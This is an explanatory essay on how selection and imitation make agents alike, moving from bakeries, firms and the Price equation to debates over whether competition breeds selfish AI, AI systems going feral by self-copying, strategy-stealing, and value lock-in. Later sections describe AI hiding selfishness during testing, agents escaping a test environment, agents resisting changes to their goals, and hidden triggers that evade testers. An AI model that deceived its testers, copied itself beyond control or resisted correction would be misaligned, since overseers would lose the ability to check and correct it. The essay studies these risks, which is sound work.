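A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gives superrationality some support. People defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. That makes sense if people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, since they don't need that evidence once they know what the other player chose. Most researchers instead say that people who don't know fail to think through both possibilities. In a 2009 study by Ilan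 Fischer, people who thought the other player was likely to choose as they did cooperated more often, but people who had already decided to cooperate might have assumed that others would too.

If superrational reasoning had brought our ancestors large gains, we might expect to see more of it today. It may be rare because they seldom met anyone similar enough for it to benefit them. They may also have had simpler ways to cooperate. Most of their dealings were probably with relatives or people they would meet again, so someone who loved her family, returned favours and stopped helping cheats would already have had most of the benefits.

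## When selection is strong enough to make agents alike

In Topper's simulations, one type could take over because conditions were nearly ideal for selection. Children almost always decided as their parents had, the rules of each game stayed the same, and he could run as many generations as he wanted. Families, firms and states compete in messier conditions, where selection may occur but be too weak to make them alike.

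One type will spread until nearly everyone belongs to it if:

- it keeps growing faster than its rivals, even after it has become common;
- successors closely resemble the agents they succeed;
- there are enough generations, or enough rounds of copying;
- the environment keeps rewarding the same type;
- its advantage is large enough to outweigh luck;
- its rivals aren't sitting at a separate local optimum, meaning an arrangement that any small change would make worse.

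In Zhang's market, for example, neither type of trader keeps its advantage once it is common, so both survive.

### Separating selection from inheritance

Even strong selection achieves nothing if successors don't take after the agents they replace. The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the two effects. Let z be an agent's score on some trait, W the number of successors it leaves, M the average of W across the population, and Δz the gap between its successors' average score and its own. Then

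change in average z = Cov(W, z) / M + E(W × Δz) / M

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agents with high scores tend to leave more successors, and E is the average over all agents. The selection term, Cov(W, z) / M, is the change that would occur if every successor were an exact copy. The transmission term, E(W × Δz) / M, adds the effect of any change in score between agents and their successors.

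Suppose half the bakeries in a country save 12% of their income and the other half save 2%, so the average is 7%. Over a generation, each thrifty bakery leaves 1.2 successors on average and each of the others leaves 0.8.

| How successors behave | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They save exactly as their predecessors did | +1 | 0 | 8% |
| Heirs of thrifty bakeries save 10%, the rest 4% | +1 | −0.4 | 7.6% |
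| They all save 7%, whoever came before them | +1 | −1 | 7% |
| They each save one point less than their predecessors | +1 | −1 | 7% |

In all four rows, thrifty bakeries leave 50% more successors than the others, but in the last two rows the average doesn't change. In the bottom row, this is because value drift cancels the entire effect of selection. Someone who counted only which bakeries had survived would think the country was becoming thriftier.

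Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, also concludes from the equation that a gene doesn't spread by saving its whole species from extinction, because animals without the gene benefit just as much. Likewise, a baker who persuades the government to abolish a tax on flour may rescue her industry, but she helps her rivals as much as herself, so public spirit like hers doesn't become more common among bakers.

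### How long it takes

Suppose a type makes up 1% of a population and grows 1% faster per generation than everyone else. It starts with one member for every 99 others, and it reaches 99% of the population when it has 99 members for every other agent. The ratio must therefore rise by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. It rises by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so the time needed is

ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924 generations

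How long that is in years depends on what is reproducing.

| Advantage | Generations from 1% to 99% | At 25 years each | At one year each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 230,000 years | 9,200 years | 13 months |
| 1% | 924 | 23,000 years | 920 years | 38 days |
| 10% | 96 | 2,400 years | 96 years | 4 days |
| 50% | 23 | 570 years | 23 years | 1 day |

The type spreads slowly when it is rare and again when it is nearly universal. With a 1% advantage, it needs about 240 generations to grow from 1% to 10% of the population and another 240 to grow from 90% to 99%. Someone who surveyed the population during the first quarter of the rise from 1% to 99% would find the type rare and might conclude that it would never become common.

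Selection over many generations also requires agents to die, or firms to go bankrupt, because a population can't keep growing. Yudkowsky imagines molecular machines that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, one of which has a harmless defect that cuts the time to 999.99999 seconds. The faster kind would need about 1.3 billion doublings to go from 1% of the population to 99%, but after fewer than 270 doublings, the machines would need more atoms than the visible universe contains. Selection could continue after that only if old machines kept breaking down and leaving material for new ones.

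### Luck and copying errors

The timetable assumes that the population is large and that the type already has many members. A new type usually starts with one member, which may die early for reasons unrelated to the type's advantage. Yudkowsky cites a standard rule that a new type's chance of taking over is about twice its advantage. A type with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of taking over and otherwise disappears. It would have to arise independently about a dozen times to have a better than even chance of taking over.

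Drift, the biologists' term for change that results from luck, is stronger in small populations. In an industry with room for exactly ten firms, the descendants of a firm with no advantage have a 10% chance of eventually filling the industry, because one of the ten lineages has to win. A 1% advantage raises this only to about 11%. In an industry of 10,000 firms, the same advantage would raise the chance from 0.01% to about 2%. As a rough rule, selection outweighs luck only if the advantage is well above one divided by the size of the population. In a world of 200 states, one divided by the population is half a percent, so slightly better institutions may not improve a state's chances much.

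A better type can also die out because people copy it badly. Suppose a method of running a family firm makes it grow 1% faster per generation, but 2% of heirs never learn the method. Relative to other firms, the number that use it changes each generation by a factor of

1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99

so the method slowly disappears. With a 10% advantage and the same rate of failure it would spread, but only to 78% of firms. At that point the firms it gains by growing faster just replace those it loses to forgetful heirs.

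DNA is copied accurately enough to avoid this problem. Yudkowsky puts its error rate at about one in 100 million per generation for each base, the chemical unit of a gene. At that rate, a gene of 1,000 bases has a better than 99% chance of passing through 768 generations unchanged. A gene with a 3% advantage needs roughly that long to spread from a single copy through a population of 100,000, after which another gene that depends on it can begin to spread.

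Copying can also be too accurate for selection to work, because selection requires differences between agents. The Foresight Institute, which works on nanotechnology, has suggested encrypting the instructions of self-copying machines so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole set. A faulty machine could not then pass on a slightly different design, so the population would stay uniform without any competition between its members.

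### When conditions change

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that new technology keeps interrupting selection among institutions. Suppose a form of government lets states grow 2% a year faster than their rivals. It would take about 460 years to spread from 1% of the world to 99%. If a new technology removed its advantage after 30 years, that form of government would have reached only 1.8%. Assadi cites the complaint that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if the next war is very different from the last.

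This may explain why many practices that look like handicaps are still common. Assadi gives the example of the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some cost to their economies, though he accepts that not everyone will agree with it. He thinks choice and imitation shape the modern world more than selection does. But he expects selection to regain its strength if technology ever stops changing, because one set of practices could then stay advantageous long enough to spread everywhere.

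Selection favored farming for thousands of years, which was long enough for nearly everyone to become a farmer. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming.

Rapid change interrupts selection only for traits whose value depends on a particular technology. A cavalry tradition loses its advantage when tanks arrive, but a habit of adopting new weapons quickly stays useful. Thrift may also stay useful, since savings help to pay for almost any new machine. A century of rapid change could therefore preserve the variety of constitutions and business methods while steadily favouring agents who learn fast and save a lot.

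### When the better arrangement is out of reach

Suppose a restaurant can make money with cheap food and few staff, or slightly more with expensive food and many trained staff. A restaurant that changes only its prices or only its staff loses money. In a town of cheap restaurants whose owners change one thing at a time, nobody will reach the more profitable arrangement. If the next town started with expensive restaurants, the two towns could stay different for generations even though selection is strong in both.

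Biologists picture this as a landscape in which height represents fitness and a valley separates two hills. In *The Selfish Machine?*, their account of AI development, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich list a smooth landscape as one mark of a typical Darwinian process and a rugged landscape as one mark of a marginal case.

The valley doesn't matter if someone introduces the better arrangement all at once. A restaurateur from the second town can open a branch in the first, and selection will then favor it. An owner with enough foresight could also change her prices and staff together. Boudry and Friederich similarly say that engineers understand enough about aircraft or software to replace a whole design at once, whereas natural selection usually proceeds by small changes. Foresight can therefore help agents become alike where blind selection would leave them different.

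### Do corporations evolve?

Yudkowsky thinks natural selection among corporations is far too weak to produce anything complicated, even though corporations compete, differ from one another, sometimes found new companies and often go bankrupt. A company's character comes largely from its leaders, who can't be copied when the company splits. If companies hardly resemble their ancestors from four generations back, then the effects of any earlier selection have faded. Even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, he estimates that selection would have had at most ten generations to act on them.

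Bankruptcy does remove incompetent companies, so the surviving companies are better on average than all the companies founded. Yudkowsky compares them to stars. Stars that burn for a long time are easier to find than stars that explode young, but stars don't pass on their longevity, and astronomers don't expect to find intricate mechanisms for burning longer.

Yudkowsky measures the difference in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. If half of all companies fail in each generation, survival supplies one bit per generation. Ten generations supply ten bits, enough to pick the best of about 1,000 designs. A company's accounting system, contracts and production line involve thousands of choices, and people made nearly all of them on purpose. In his view, people design the company, and the market adds a few bits by determining whether it survives.

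His full list of requirements, which includes accurate inheritance over many generations and the frequent replacement of much of the population, is for building a complex adaptation, such as an eye. Agents can become alike with much less. One reader of the post gave the example of a self-copying machine with a circuit that controls when it stops. A single mutation that breaks the circuit could fill the world with machines that don't stop, without anything complicated evolving. Similarly, a few dozen generations of companies couldn't evolve a stock exchange, but they might be enough to spread a simple trait, such as a preference for reinvesting profits, if its advantage were large and new managers inherited it.

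### Copying without offspring

Other readers of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* replied that companies copy successful ideas without reproducing. One cited Eric Beinhocker's view in *The Origin of Wealth* that the business plan evolves and the corporation only carries it.

Imitation can spread a method much faster than differences in growth can. Suppose each firm in an industry looks at one randomly chosen rival a year and, if the rival has a better method, adopts it half the time. The method goes from 1% of firms to 99% in about 19 years, and no firm has to fail. If the method spread only because its users grew 1% a year faster than other firms, this would take more than nine centuries.

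Whether this counts as selection depends on whether the population is made up of firms or business plans. If it is made up of firms, no firm has left more successors than another, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and the transmission term accounts for all the change. If it is made up of business plans, the better plan has multiplied, and the selection term accounts for its success. The industry becomes equally uniform in either case.

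Imitation also has limits. A reader of Yudkowsky's post doubted that people copy business plans accurately, because the same idea means different things to different managers. Another said that W. Edwards Deming and others had urged American manufacturers since the 1930s to adopt statistical quality control, but that few had by the late 1980s. This is one person's impression, without figures, but it fits Winter's objection that rivals may be unable to learn what made a firm successful.

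Fast imitation also weakens selection on values. Suppose a baker who gives her profits to a monastery invents a cheaper oven. If her rivals take twenty years to copy it, her bakery may expand across the country, and the monastery grows rich. If they copy it within a year, every bakery becomes as efficient as hers and she gains almost nothing. The whole industry then uses her oven without adopting her religion. Boudry and Friederich argue more generally that natural selection weakens when lineages freely share improvements.

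### Wild animals or domestic ones?

AI systems could meet some of these conditions far better than corporations do. Software can be copied almost perfectly, and new versions can follow one another in months or less. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition would select for selfish AI. He says AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, later versions resemble earlier ones, and people adopt some more than others. He expects competing companies and armies to hand more decisions to the most effective systems, and he expects those systems to be the ones that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. For example, an AI that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. He adds that animals help others mainly when they are related or can expect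 a favour in return, and he doubts that either reason would lead advanced AI to help people.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but deny that selfishness follows from them. Dogs meet the conditions too, but people decide which dogs breed, and for most breeds they have chosen friendly and obedient ones. A dog that attacks people usually has no more puppies. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, because people choose which ones to develop, release and discard, rather than leaving this to competition in the wild.

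A domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army could breed AI to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich claim that the result depends on what the breeders want, and they expect developers to weed out selfish or deceitful systems.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads an AI's design at the expense of others, whatever the AI wants, so a program that companies buy because it replaces their staff can count as selfish. Boudry and Friederich use it for an AI that aims at its own survival regardless of what its designers intended. Competition could easily make programs that replace staff common without producing any that resist being switched off.

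### Competition between breeders

Breeders also compete, which is a problem for the comparison with dogs. Suppose two companies sell AI systems and start with equal numbers in use. One tests its systems carefully, which limits growth in the number in use to 20% a year. The other skips most tests, and its number grows by 50% a year. After ten years, the careless company's systems outnumber the careful company's by more than nine to one. The population has moved towards what careless breeders produce, even though people have controlled every copy throughout.

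Boudry (2025) answers in *The Selfish Machine* that customers can make competition favour safety. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety above all. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. He says that nuclear power also became safer, mainly because the public feared radiation. Rival governments would not want an AI that might turn on them either, however much they wanted a powerful one.

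These examples work because people noticed the danger. A plane crash is in the news within hours, but an AI that only rarely misleads its owner may look excellent until it has done damage. Buyers can't punish a fault they haven't seen, so competition seems likely to remove the faults that customers notice but much less reliable at removing the rest.

*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. When Boudry replied that AI was still firmly domesticated, the three answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare disasters. Suppose a system fails catastrophically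 once in a million uses. A company that tests it 10,000 times has only a 1% chance of seeing a failure, but if customers then use it a million times a day, it will fail about once a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the risk but says it isn't new, since people bred dogs by their outward traits for millennia without understanding genetics. The comparison is weaker for an AI that understands how its breeders choose, since it could hide a selfish streak during testing. Boudry and Friederich recognise this, but reply that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without prompting its designers to step in, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no convincing reason to expect that.

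That answers the claim that selection creates selfishness, but selection might still preserve selfishness that arose in some other way. If an accident of training made one system in a thousand both selfish and good at hiding it, those systems would pass the tests that remove selfish systems that hide it badly.

Boudry also argues that today's AI systems can't be deceptive in the way animals are. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, but he says a released language model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This seems too strong. If users give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, and the company trains its next model on those ratings, flattery helps shape the next model. This doesn't require the model to want anything. The feedback is slower and less direct than natural selection on moths, and the company can stop it only if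 it notices it.

### If AI escaped its breeders

Both sides agree about what would happen if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without human control. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral and think it could gravely endanger human societies. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another essay by Boudry, published in Quillette, explains that such a population would be hard to get rid of because the copies best at surviving people's attempts to destroy them would be the ones that multiply. People have tried for centuries to eradicate infectious human diseases and have succeeded only with smallpox.

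They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think the abilities could make evolution possible. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* made a similar argument from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack showed that agents can escape containment. For selection to begin, they would also have to keep multiplying outside and pass on differences that affect how fast they spread.

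Selection needs variation, and exact copies don't differ, so it matters where the variation would come from. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear whether he expects copying errors, deliberate changes by designers or something else. A summary of work by Müller and colleagues, from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, suggests that it could come from the AI systems themselves. Unlike animals, they could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. If such systems copied themselves every hour, a version with a 10% advantage could go from 1% of the population to 99% in four days.

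Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the line between breeding and an open ecosystem without a way to measure it. They propose assessing the whole system in which an AI operates for its ability to evolve, in addition to assessing the model's abilities. The conditions for convergence suggest measuring, for example, how often copies appear without approval, how much they differ, how faithfully they pass on those differences, and how quickly they replace older ones.

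The two sides are closer on policy than on the size of the danger. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control over how AI reproduces, and to plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry distrusts planning for the worst because it ignores the benefits people lose by holding a technology back, and he blames similar caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves.

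AI systems that escaped human control might not be subject to blind selection either. Boudry and Friederich point out that sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own evolution, deciding by their own criteria which traits to develop and which to remove.

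## The case that far-sighted agents can keep their values

An agent that understands competition can plan for it. Suppose a family wants to build cathedrals but notices that families who build nothing get rich faster. It can put off building for a few centuries and save as hard as its rivals until then. If enough agents can plan like this, competition may make them behave alike for a long time without making them want the same things.

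### Why distant goals call for resources

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued along these lines in 2013, in response to the common fear that competition will gradually replace empathy with ruthless self-interest. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of its own members. If the first group spent everything on happiness, the second could take over the territory. The first group would do better to gather resources and defend itself, or join others in stopping the second group's expansion, and make people happy once its share was safe.

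His reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent that cares about the distant future will achieve more of what it wants if it, or a successor with the same aims, survives and holds resources.
2. An agent that plans well will see this and act on it.
3. So agents with different long-term aims will behave in much the same way while they compete.
4. Selection needs differences in growth, so it will not favour one of these aims over another.

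The fourth step is consistent with the replicator equation. If every aim leads to the same growth, each aim's share of the population stays the same, apart from random changes.

Selection has clearly shaped what animals want, which seems to be evidence that far-sighted agents could not keep their values either. Christiano gives two reasons why the past may be a poor guide. The first is that animals, including people, rarely work backwards from a distant outcome. A squirrel buries nuts because it has an urge to, and without that urge it would not work out that it needs a store for the winter. Selection therefore had to supply such urges directly. Christiano sees something similar in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those with other aims find it hard to pursue growth as a means without compromising those aims.

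The second reason is that inheritance has been unreliable. Parents can't choose their children's values, and a foundation can only grow by hiring people who bring their own. Suppose that each new generation of staff keeps 80% of the difference between the founder's values and those of an ordinary applicant. About a third of the difference remains after five generations, and about a tenth after ten. A founder who expands her influence very cleverly can't be sure of passing on her far-sightedness either.

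Christiano thought machine intelligence could remove both obstacles. Machines might reason from distant goals to present actions, and each generation might set the values of the next directly. His argument is a prediction about agents that plan and pass on their values much better than people do, so human history is a poor test of it.

### Selection for patience

The argument applies only to aims that concern the distant future. Suppose two funds start equal, but one grows at 5% a year and the other at 4% because it pays out more to its owners. After 500 years, the first is about 120 times as large, since (1.05/1.04)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 120. The ratio is the same whether the first fund is saving for a hospital or for a statue of its founder.

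Christiano concludes that selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, as the more patient trader did in the market models. People who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it. Someone who cares what government looks like in a hundred years will use her political influence to shape its institutions rather than to win this year's votes. If selection works well, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then, or their successors. People's preferences about their own near future will gradually lose influence.

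He expects this to help altruists. Most of what people want for themselves concerns their own lifetimes, so if only their long-term wishes counted, he thinks the result would look much like the moral views they profess. He expects reflection to narrow people's moral disagreements. He guesses that a fair bargain between everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than getting exactly what he wants, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he formed this impression mostly from academics and intellectuals.

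The argument that selection for growth favors patience is much stronger than the argument that selection for patience favors altruism. Selection works against impatient altruists as well as impatient egoists. A donor who gives everything to famine relief this year has no fund left to grow. Selfish people can also be patient. Someone who expected to live for ten thousand years would have selfish reasons to save for centuries, and a king may care a lot about whether his family still rules long after his death.

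Altruists gain from selection only if they are more likely than other people to be patient. Suppose they are 10% of the population, and 20% of them are patient compared with 2% of everyone else. If the patient eventually hold all the wealth, altruists will hold about 53% of it. If altruists were just as likely as other people to be patient, they would hold 10%.

Christiano calls selection for patience one of the most solid features of an uncertain future, though he would not be very surprised if something blocked it indefinitely. He also thinks that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they held only 1% of its resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations. This second claim depends on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good.

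Patience creates its own problem, because a fund eventually has to spend its money. A fund that plans to build its hospital in 2500 will fall behind one that saves until 3000, which will fall behind one that saves until 4000. If growth could continue forever, the most influential funds would always be those that had not yet built anything.

### What values cost during expansion

Growth might not continue forever, and the cost of a value depends on when an agent pays for it. Suppose two families earn the same return, but one spends 1% of its wealth on cathedrals every year. After 500 years, that family has less than a hundredth of the other's wealth. If it saves for 500 years instead, it is as rich as the other family and can start building then.

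In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to space settlement. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with rich and happy lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. Robin Hanson had warned that such competition could burn up "the cosmic commons", as colonists consumed whole star systems to travel slightly faster. Shulman replied that the first civilisation could also travel at nearly full speed and delay creating happy lives until it had reached the most distant galaxies available to it.

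All it would need to carry is its instructions. A probe that can cross space and build more probes already needs an AI system, maps of the sky and a large store of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that directions for what to do afterwards might add a billionth to the stored data. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so he guessed that the extra load might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the faster probe had travelled 10 billion light years, the slower one would be

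10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light years

behind, or less than four light days. A small difference in the spacing of the stars could matter more. The directions could be shorter still if they simply told the probes to obey orders that would follow later.

In an endless race, even a speed difference of one part in a trillion would be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the slower civilisation would be a trillion light years behind, and the faster one could surround it and take almost everything. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach them. Shulman put the limit at a small number of billions of light years, which leaves little distance over which selection can favour the faster civilisation. Wasting resources to gain speed also becomes less worthwhile as fewer unclaimed galaxies remain within reach.

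Hanson accepted that patient colonists could do this, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it.

Shulman's exact figures are guesses, but his main point does not depend on them, because the information about what to do later would weigh very little compared with an engine. His conclusion does require the winners to eventually stop competing. If neighbours could attack a settled star system at any time, its owners might have to keep devoting resources to defence and never create happy lives. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders. He also suggested that owners under threat could use their resources quickly rather than spread them over trillions of years, although they would get less from them.

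### Copying a winning strategy

Strategy-stealing means adopting a rival's winning strategy to serve one's own values later. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the player who goes second had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so she would win too. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

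Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies the idea to competition between people and AI systems that don't share their aims. The assumption is that whatever such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money, meaning that its holders can decide later what to use it for.

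Jessica Taylor used this assumption in an earlier argument that runs roughly as follows. Suppose an AI with alien aims controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, each should expect to end up with at least as much influence as the AI, so together they should keep about 99% of it.

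The argument needs several things to be true:

- The groups compete for a fixed total. If the total can shrink, an agent that doesn't mind ruin can extract payment by threatening to destroy things that others value.
- It is equally easy to build AI systems and institutions for every goal. A company can check whether an AI raised its profits much more easily than whether it made people wiser.
- Agents with different goals need the same things to survive. People who want to decide later what they value have to stay alive in the meantime, which takes food and clean air that an AI can do without.
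- People are no easier to talk out of their goals than their rivals are.

Where these conditions fail, some values have an advantage that agents can't remove by planning. Joe Carlsmith worries that the advantage would go to agents that value growth and power for their own sake.

In the discussion below Christiano's essay, the writer Wei Dai pointed out that people could keep their share of influence and still not get what they want if, for example, they needed to act before a certain date. Christiano had also said that if people care less about the future than an AI does, the AI gains only a one-time advantage. For example, if people spent half of their 99% share on present pleasures and then saved as carefully as the AI, its share would rise from 1% to about 2% and stay there. Dai objected that if people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the future, even a one-time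 loss could deprive them of much of the future's potential value. Christiano shared some of this worry, and added that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai's other objection is that an AI that respects its owner's wishes will also respect her errors, while a rival AI with its own aims has no such handicap. The owner might not understand her rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that she needn't understand it, because she could tell her AI to make money and keep that money under her control, and the AI could work out how. This seems a good answer only if she can trust the AI to keep serving her while it does things she can't follow. Copying a rival's strategy therefore depends on whether an agent's values can survive in its successors.

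### Why agents protect their goals

The family that saves for three centuries needs its heirs to still want cathedrals at the end. A far-sighted agent has a reason to keep its goals from changing, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a robot built to play chess resists an attempt to make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess, even though the changed robot would be perfectly happy with its new life.

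Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives" because sufficiently advanced AI systems would have them unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. Nick Bostrom refined the idea in 2012 by separating an agent's final goals, which can be almost anything, from instrumental goals that serve nearly any final goal, such as surviving, gaining resources and keeping the same final goals. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had studied agents that can rewrite their own code. According to Hibbard, Schmidhuber concluded in 2009 that these agents would not choose to change their goals in ways that conflicted with their existing ones.

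These arguments apply to agents that care about future results and can foresee what a change would do to them. Many people welcome experiences that change what they want, such as going to university or having children. This doesn't have to be short-sighted. If someone values good judgement more than her present opinions, letting a strong argument change her opinions serves her values.

Even an agent that cares only about its present goal should sometimes agree to change it. Omohundro gives three cases, which he considers rare and artificial. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A system defeated in war would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed, and a criminal one might agree to rehabilitation for similar reasons.

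Suppose a charity that plants trees is nearly bankrupt. It has a 10% chance of surviving on its own, and would plant a million trees if it did, so the expected number is 100,000. A company offers to pay the charity's debts if it adopts a second aim, promoting the company's products, and devotes half of all future spending to that aim. The charity would then plant 500,000 trees, so someone who cared only about trees should accept.

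The charity will judge its next offer by both aims. If it makes ten such deals, and each halves the share of spending that goes to trees, only about 0.1% of spending will still go to them. Each deal might be sensible by the aims the charity had at the time, yet the founder's aim would have almost disappeared. Whether such cases are rare depends on how often agents are weak enough to need a rescue.

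Other agents can also give an agent a reason to change its goals by responding to what it wants. Häggström (2020) introduces a paper on this that he wrote with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In one example, an AI that expects blackmail changes its goals so that giving in would be worse for it than almost anything else, and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. Like Ruth's anger in the orchard, the new goal helps the AI because others can see it. Another example is an AI that wants paperclips. It would do best to keep that goal and fool people into thinking it was friendly. But if it really has changed its goal, it will no longer want to turn people into paperclips, even once it is powerful enough to do so.

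### Storing a value for a million years

An agent may want to keep a goal without being able to. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

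The argument starts from the limits of written records. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little for anyone to know what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with an institution's founders until it understood what they meant.

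Digital storage makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose each copy of a single bit, a one or a zero, has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, which is much higher than on normal hardware. If the errors are independent and we go with the majority of several copies, the risk of getting the bit wrong falls very quickly as copies are added.

| Copies | Chance that most are wrong after a year |
|---|---|
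| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion |

If someone compares eleven copies every year and corrects any that disagree with the majority, the bit has about a 99.96% chance of staying right for a million years. Without this yearly check, each copy would have a 43% chance of being wrong after a century, and the majority would be too unreliable to be much use. More advanced error-correcting codes achieve very low error rates with much less extra storage than full copies.

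Errors are not always independent. A meteor that hits a computer, for example, damages every bit at once. An agent can guard against this by keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. A large accident is easy to notice, so the agent would detect the loss of one site before the others failed. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the information.

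Assadi argues that AGI could keep values fixed because AI systems can correct errors, need not age or die, can be duplicated like other software, and can go back to an earlier state if their goals drift. He adds that this would count as humanity choosing its future only if some group of people had decided at one point which goals to give the systems.

### Checking the copies against the original

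An agent's values can drift even if they are stored perfectly, because an agent that acts in the world has to learn, and what it learns may change what it wants. This would be a small problem if an AI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, but human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and AI values might be too. The meaning of a goal can also shift, for example if an AI told to preserve democracy eventually meets forms of government that democracy's founders never imagined.

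Finnveden and colleagues suggest using the stored original to decide difficult questions. The institution would start a fresh copy, which has had no chance to drift, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for a decision. It could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss their answers. If the decision depends on the order in which they heard the arguments, something has probably gone wrong.

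Everyday work needs methods that use fewer resources. An AI whose task requires little memory could return to a well-tested state after each job. An AI engineer has to think about a problem for a long time, so copies that had spent much less time on the problem could check and approve each new design. Other systems could put a copy through simulated emergencies to see whether it stayed loyal, or inspect its internal workings for hidden aims.

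Some triggers for bad behaviour are hard to test for. An AI might plan to misbehave only when it saw the factors of some enormous number. It could recognise the factors by multiplying them together, but its testers could not find them. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise the AI whenever it met such an input, or look for the plan directly in its computations.

Majority votes among copies remove random drift, but they don't help if every copy makes the same mistake. Because the copies are alike, an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. An institution that was cautious enough could keep its systems away from any argument that caused trouble. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy and halt technological progress, so that nothing happened that its founders hadn't considered.

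The same methods can block moral learning. Suppose the founders of an institution in 1750 saw nothing wrong with slavery and stored copies of their minds. A later copy that had heard the case for abolition might want to free the slaves, and the stored copies would report this as drift. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this problem and say it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few sources of change it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also warn that resetting and testing minds could be seriously wrong if AI systems have interests of their own.

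### Keeping a value and keeping power

Value lock-in requires a set of values to keep control as well as to survive, and error correction only helps with survival. A disc in a vault could preserve someone's values perfectly without affecting anything. A fund with an unchangeable charter could grow at 4% a year while rivals that started at the same size grew at 5%, and after 500 years it would hold less than a hundredth of what each of them held.

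States have lost control for several reasons that have little to do with forgetting their aims. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because other countries defeated it. Soldiers and officials sometimes overthrow the governments they serve. Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, so most dictators seem to lose power for reasons other than ageing.

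AGI could remove some of these dangers. Loyal machines could replace the soldiers and officials who might rebel, and they would not age. Rivals are harder to deal with, and here Finnveden and colleagues rely on the assumption that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The institution would then be something like a singleton.

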